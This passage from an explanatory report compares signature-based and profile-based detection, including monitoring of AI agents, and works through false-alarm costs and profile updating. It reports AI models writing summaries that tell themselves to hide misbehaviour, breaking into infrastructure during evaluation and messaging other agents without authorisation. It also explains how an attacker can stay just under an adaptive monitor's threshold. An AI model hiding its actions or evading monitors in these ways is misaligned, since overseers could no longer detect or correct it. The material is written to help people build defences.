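The new types cut the score by about half. Retraining on all the data recovered much of the loss, but the score on the original types fell from 0.905 to 0.817. Alboushy and colleagues attribute the drop to the training set covering six types instead of three, which gave the original types less weight. Adding a signature does not weaken the existing ones in this way, and neither does adding a GAVEL rule that combines elements its network already detects.

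These scores are probably optimistic. Each type of attack came from its own network address, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise machines rather than attacks, and Alboushy and colleagues call their results an upper bound. The attacks labelled as new were also not entirely new. About 93% of the events in that part of the data were exposures of sensitive data, which the paper describes as side effects of database-attack and scanning tools, and the same tools produced two of the original attack types.

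Every day, the researchers' system tests its classifier on a collection of labelled events and retrains it if accuracy is below 90%. They prefer this to a fixed schedule, which might retrain too late or at the wrong time. But a new attack can't lower the measured accuracy until an analyst has labelled examples of it, so the system still depends on somebody noticing the attack. The classifier also trains on the same collection that the daily test uses, so after retraining, the test will tend to overstate how well the classifier handles new events.

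The study did not include a profile, which could have been used to try to detect the three new types without any labels. It therefore shows how much worse a classifier performs when attacks change, but not how much of that decline a profile would have avoided.

### When the profile goes out of date

Profile-based detection avoids retraining for each new attack, but the operator still has to retrain the profile when normal behaviour changes. Attackers choose when to use a new attack, so a defender who retrains for each one has to catch up. Many changes in an agent's normal behaviour, however, come from its operator, who decides when to install a new model or tool and can rebuild the profile before relying on it again.

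New models can differ a lot from the ones they replace. An agent writes summaries for itself so that it can continue a long task. Mediafax reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 0.27%.

A model's behaviour can also depend on its setting. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would break into infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The tests measured misbehaviour, not ordinary work, but they suggest that a profile learned from a model in one setting may not fit the same model in another. New tools cause the most obvious mismatch, since a detector like Praetor blocks every call to a tool that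 was absent from training.

Rebuilding the profile can make misbehaviour part of "normal". If an operator had built a profile from 10,000 of those GPT-5.6 Sol summaries, about 215 of them would have contained instructions to hide something. A profile that ignores frequency, as stide's does, would have accepted such instructions from then on. The operator could have removed the 215 summaries only by knowing what to look for, and OpenAI did not discover this behaviour until 9 July, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

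The shared software store presents the same problem. A profile built from its April traffic could have flagged the first message between agents in May, but one built in June would have included weeks of these messages and might have treated further ones as ordinary traffic.

### Fixed, periodic and continuous updating

An operator can keep a profile fixed, relearn it at intervals or update it continuously. Another invented example shows the risks of each. An agent sends 40 messages a day on average, and the detector raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 20 above the profile's average. The operator can:

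- keep the average fixed at 40;
- recalculate it every 30 days from the previous 30 days; or
- update it every evening, as 0.9 × the old average + 0.1 × the day's total.

Two separate changes could each begin just after the 30-day profile is recalculated. In one, a new model version harmlessly sends 65 messages a day. In the other, an attacker makes the agent send extra messages but always keeps the day's total 19 above the profile's current average, which never triggers an alarm.

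| | Fixed | Relearned every 30 days | Updated daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of false alarms after the new model version | No end | 30 | 3 |
| Total the attacker can reach on day 31 without an alarm | 59 | 78 | 116 |

The profile that adapts fastest to the harmless change also lets the attacker increase the number of messages the most. With daily updates, the attacker raises the average by 1.9 messages a day, to 97 after 30 days. The fixed profile limits the attacker to 59 messages, but raises a false alarm every day for as long as the new model runs.

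The operator could keep a sudden attack out of the daily profile by leaving out any day that raised an alarm. However, every day with the new model version would also raise an alarm, so the profile would never adapt to it. Leaving out these days would not affect the patient attacker, who never raises an alarm.

A continuously updated profile can come to treat misbehaviour as normal even when nobody is trying to evade detection. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one training run. If the increase was gradual enough, a profile updated throughout that run could have adjusted to it without raising an alarm.

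Periodic relearning gives people a chance to inspect the data before it enters the profile. Inspection takes time, so people may be tempted to automate it. Alboushy and colleagues propose automatically adding events to the training data when their classifier classifies them with high confidence, and sending only the doubtful ones to an analyst. They warn that the developer must first adjust the confidence scores to match the classifier's real accuracy.

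That adjustment may not hold for new attacks, since nobody has examples to check it on. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested classified attacks as harmless with high confidence. A system that relied on such scores would add those attacks to its training data as harmless examples without an analyst seeing them.

An update can reduce coverage even when all the new data are harmless, as in Li and Das's example of stide. An operator can check for this by replaying known attacks after each update to see whether they still raise alarms. This test cannot show whether the detector has stopped detecting attacks that nobody has recorded.

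It also helps to keep old profiles for comparison. In the message example, each of the attacker's days looks much like the day before, but comparing profiles a month apart shows that the average has risen from 40 to 97. If the operator has installed no new model and given the agent no new work, someone should find out why it is sending so much more mail before accepting the new average as normal.

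## What does wider coverage cost in false alarms, and how can the two methods be combined?

Nearly everything a detector examines is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones. The rarer attacks are, the more false alarms there are for each real one.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a detector examines N events, of which a share π are attacks. If its detection rate is d and its false-positive rate is f, it raises Nπd alarms over attacks and N(1 − π)f over harmless events. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is therefore

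precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The detector in the first section's table (d = 90%, f = 1%) had a precision of 48% when 1% of events were attacks. If one event in 10,000 were an attack, its precision would be 0.9%.

The same formula gives the ratio of real alarms to false ones:

real alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × (d / f)

The operator usually can't change π. Raising d from 70% to 100% raises the ratio by 43%, while cutting f from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by 100. So when attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

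In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to a site with a few dozen workstations. Such a site might log a million audit records a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The table is based on these assumptions.

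| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if d = 100% | Precision if d = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 or lower. Even that rate may be too high. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, and detecting attacks doesn't help if operators ignore the alarms.

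Axelsson's anomaly detection results came from one study of two statistical detectors, both with false-positive rates at least ten times too high for this requirement. The best signature-based detector in a DARPA evaluation came close to meeting it, but so did a hidden Markov model of programs' system calls, which Axelsson listed separately. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against detectors that profile programs with narrow jobs.

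The argument is also strongest for brief attacks. As Axelsson acknowledges, an intruder using a stolen account may affect many more records, which gives the detector more chances to catch the intrusion. A detector can also classify a user's whole day instead of each event, which leaves far fewer harmless cases to misclassify.

### One day with each method

In this invented example, a company's AI agents run 100,000 sessions a day. Twenty sessions contain an attack, 15 of known kinds and five of new kinds.

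| | Signatures | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks caught (of 15) | 14 | 9 |
| New attacks caught (of 5) | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms | 10 | about 1,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| Precision | 58% | 1.2% |

A false-positive rate of 1% would look respectable in many papers, and the profile's detection rate of 60% is not far below the signatures' 70%. Yet almost 99 of every 100 alarms from the profile are false. On a test set where half the sessions were attacks, the same profile would have a precision of 98%. (The precision measured on agent traces, discussed two sections ago, assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, a hundred times the share here.)

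F1 scores have the same problem. Anjum (2026), in *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection*, points out that a detector that flags every event has an F1 score of 2π/(1 + π). That is 67% when half the events are attacks, but 0.04% in this example.

Suppose the company already uses signatures, and the 14 attacks they catch include the nine known attacks that the profile catches. Adding the profile would then catch three more attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or some 330 for each extra attack.

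Half of the profile's alarms would be real if it raised only 12 false alarms a day alongside its 12 real ones. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.012%, so the company would have to cut false alarms by a factor of more than 80 without missing more attacks.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) similarly argue in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that even a modest false-positive rate can make a prompt-screening detector unusable, because most prompts are harmless. If the detector blocks prompts automatically, a false alarm makes a user's request fail as well as taking up an analyst's time.

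### Alarm counts from working systems

The example is generous to signatures. Real ones can be very noisy, as Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, found when they analysed 115 million alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre. The alerts came from a network monitor with predefined rules. Between December 2020 and July 2022, it raised about 25,000 a day, for these reasons:

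| Reason for the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an event that correctly matches a rule but has an acceptable explanation, such as a scan by a security company the centre had hired. The rules' precision was about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Even the 0.01% overstates how many attacks there were, because all 1,114 alerts for successful attacks came from three attacks, one of which caused 1,101 of them.

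Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Even with this volume, four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 triggered no relevant alert.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report much the same from security staff, who attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. More accurate matching would not remove these alerts, because the rules already match the activity they were written to describe. Someone would have to make the rules more specific or add exceptions for the local network. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research suggesting that unspecific rules trouble security teams more than missing rules do.

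Making a signature more general can catch more variants of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of the base-rate paper, Axelsson warns that this also increases the risk of false alarms. Signatures and profiles therefore face the same trade-off, although a profile usually starts with much wider coverage.

Operators have published hardly any comparable counts for deployed profiles in 2025 or 2026, and apparently none for profiles of AI agents. Anjum cites a report of 20 service disruptions and 52 false positives since December 2022 for a deployed network anomaly detector. If the detector caught all 20 disruptions, its precision was 28%. But it looks for network faults, not attacks, and its false-positive rate can't be calculated because the figures don't include the number of harmless events. A survey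 by the security company Rapid7 (2025) gives no such counts in its summary, but reports that detection coverage has expanded while precision has not kept pace.

### Judging an anomaly

An alarm from a profile usually takes longer to judge than one from a signature, because it shows only that something is unusual. For example, when a signature raises an alarm because an agent sent mail to an address it first saw on a web page, the analyst can look up the address and check whether the user asked for the message. If a profile raises an alarm because the agent used its tools in an unfamiliar order, the analyst has to find out what the task was, whether someone recently changed the model or its tools, and whether the result did any harm. That may mean reading the whole trace and asking the user.

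A team can also write a procedure for handling each signature's alerts and reuse it, whereas two anomalies with the same score may have nothing else in common. Even with rules, explaining alerts can take a lot of local knowledge. The most persistent "attacker" in Yang and colleagues' data, active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

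Suppose, in the invented example, that an analyst needs two minutes for each signature alarm and ten for each profile alarm. The 24 signature alarms take 48 minutes a day. The 1,012 profile alarms take almost 169 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

### When the price is worth paying

Let c be the cost of reviewing one profile alarm, and H the harm that the company avoids by catching one new attack. Someone has to review all 1,012 alarms to find the three extra attacks, so the profile is worth running if

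3H > 1,012c, or H > 337c

If a review costs $10, catching a new attack has to save at least about $3,400. A stolen customer database could easily cost more than that, but a single misleading answer about opening hours probably wouldn't. H is smaller than the full harm of the attack if the alarm comes after the agent has sent the data.

This calculation shows whether the profile is better than no profile, but not whether its threshold is right. Suppose a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms to 100 and still catch six known attacks and two new ones. That would require 108 reviews, or $540 per new attack. Returning to the lower threshold adds 904 reviews and catches one more new attack, at a cost of $9,040. A company that saves $5,000 by catching a new attack should therefore use the higher threshold, even though the average cost per new attack at the lower one, $3,400, is less than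 $5,000.

A company can also limit the profile to agents that can do serious damage. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions involve an agent that can move money, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 50 false alarms a day. The profile then won't detect attacks on the other agents, but missing those attacks may cost less than reviewing the extra alarms.

### Running both, or requiring both to agree

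The next table continues the invented example. It assumes that signatures and profiles raise false alarms independently. The last row is explained below.

| Arrangement | Known attacks caught (of 15) | New attacks caught (of 5) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either method responds | 14 | 3 | about 1,010 | 1.7% |
| Alarm only if both respond | 9 | 0 | about 0.1 | 99% |
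| Signatures, plus profile alarms that pass a second check | 14 | 2.6 | about 93 | 15% |

Alerting when either method flags an event gives the widest coverage if the two miss different attacks, but it also keeps nearly all the false alarms of both. Alerting only when both agree removes almost every false alarm, but it misses all new attacks because the signatures don't respond to them.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a detector for AI agents that employees run without permission. The detector combines several kinds of evidence, such as network connections, behaviour and configuration. Any one kind may reveal an agent, but the finding is more certain when several agree. The detector found all of the artificial agents in the test without using a signature for any particular product.

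The detector flagged none of nine harmless episodes, but a detector with a 25% false-positive rate would have about an 8% chance of doing the same. An earlier version flagged one of those episodes, in which a developer's settings made an ordinary script look connected to a language model.

### Filtering one method's alarms

A company can reduce false alarms and keep most of the profile's coverage by checking each alarm from the profile again before it reaches an analyst. If the second check passes a share d₂ of the real alarms and f₂ of the false ones, the two stages together have a detection rate of d × d₂ and a false-positive rate of f × f₂.

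*From Noise to Signal* (2026) suggests how well a language model might work as the second check. In a small test on security logs, Llama 3.1 8B caught 45 of 51 anomalous scenarios. Wazuh, a rule-based system, caught 16, and OpenSearch, a statistical one, caught 13. The language model also falsely flagged two of 24 normal scenarios, while Wazuh flagged one and OpenSearch flagged none.

The two false positives are 8.3% of the normal scenarios, and at that rate the model would raise about 8,300 false alarms a day if it examined all 100,000 sessions. If it examined only the profile's 1,012 alarms, it would flag about 83 of the false ones and, on average, 2.6 of the three new attacks. The last row of the table adds these to the signatures' alarms.

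A real filter would probably do worse, because the profile flags the strangest harmless sessions, which are likely to be harder to judge than ordinary ones. Also, 24 normal scenarios are too few to measure f₂ well. *From Noise to Signal* recommends language models as an additional layer, not a replacement for the existing detectors.

The anomaly detector can also run before the signature-based one. Tombini, Debar and colleagues proposed this order for web servers, pairing a drastic anomaly detector with a sensitive signature-based one. The combination sorts events into normal, intrusive and "unqualified", meaning neither recognised as safe nor known to be an attack. They reported fewer false alarms and unqualified events.

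In the invented example, running the profile first would cut the signatures' false alarms from ten to about 0.1, because the signatures would be applied only to the 1,012 sessions the profile flags. They would identify nine of these as known attacks, leaving the three new attacks among about 1,000 harmless sessions that also match no signature. But five known attacks that the signatures could have caught would be missed, because the profile classifies those sessions as normal. This arrangement makes most sense when the signatures are too sensitive to run on every session.

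Yang and colleagues suggest instead using profiles to look for unusual patterns in the alerts that rules have already raised. They scored each alert type by its rarity and added up the scores of the different types that each computer triggered in a day. All three successful attacks in the period they examined produced unusually high totals. Three attacks are too few to set a reliable threshold, and the method can't detect an attack that raised no alerts.

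*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared detection methods in a simulated company. Signatures found 73% of the anomalous cases, but with 4,640 false positives a day. With a limit of ten false positives a day, signatures found none, behaviour baselines found 7%, and a method that combined evidence and weighted it by rarity found 49%. At equal recall, that method produced 30 false positives a day, against 290 for a simpler way of combining the same kinds of evidence. The exact figures are a poor guide to real networks because they come from a simulation, but the fixed limit on false alarms makes the comparison more useful than one based on recall alone.

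Filters can also discard information that analysts need. At the supercomputing centre, the network monitor issued a single alert for a scan of many computers. This reduced the number of alerts but often removed the addresses of the scanned computers. The researchers had to recover them from connection logs, which the centre kept for only two years.

### Turning anomalies into signatures

After an analyst confirms that an anomaly was an attack, the team can write a signature that makes repeats easier to identify. If the same 20 attacks happened again the next day, signatures for the three new ones that the profile caught would raise the number that signatures catch from 14 to 17. If each new signature caused one false alarm a day, signatures would cause 13 in total, compared with about 1,010 for running both methods. The company would still need the profile for the next new attack, and the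 two attacks that the profile missed would still have no signature.

Researchers have tried to automate this step. Hwang, Cai and colleagues built a system that generates signatures from anomalous episodes in internet traffic (*Hybrid Intrusion Detection with Weighted Signature Generation over Anomalous Internet Episodes*, 2007). *Automatic generation of HTTP intrusion signatures by selective identification of anomalies* (2015) describes a method that scores requests to a web service by how anomalous they are and uses the scores to generate signatures.

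Turning alarms into signatures automatically saves time but makes precision more important. If the company in the example did this with every profile alarm without checking it, about 1,000 of the 1,012 signatures would describe harmless activity. Each time that activity recurred, it would set off another false alarm, now labelled as a known attack. A team can instead record confirmed harmless anomalies as exceptions to avoid reviewing them again, but an attacker who imitates an exception will get past the profile.

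A confirmed incident can improve coverage even when no detector caught it, as happened at the supercomputing centre. An intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's servers, and the network monitor raised no alert. The team learned of the incident from another source and wrote rules to detect this behaviour. When someone later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, the monitor raised one relevant alert, among almost 25,000 that day, and the team caught it.
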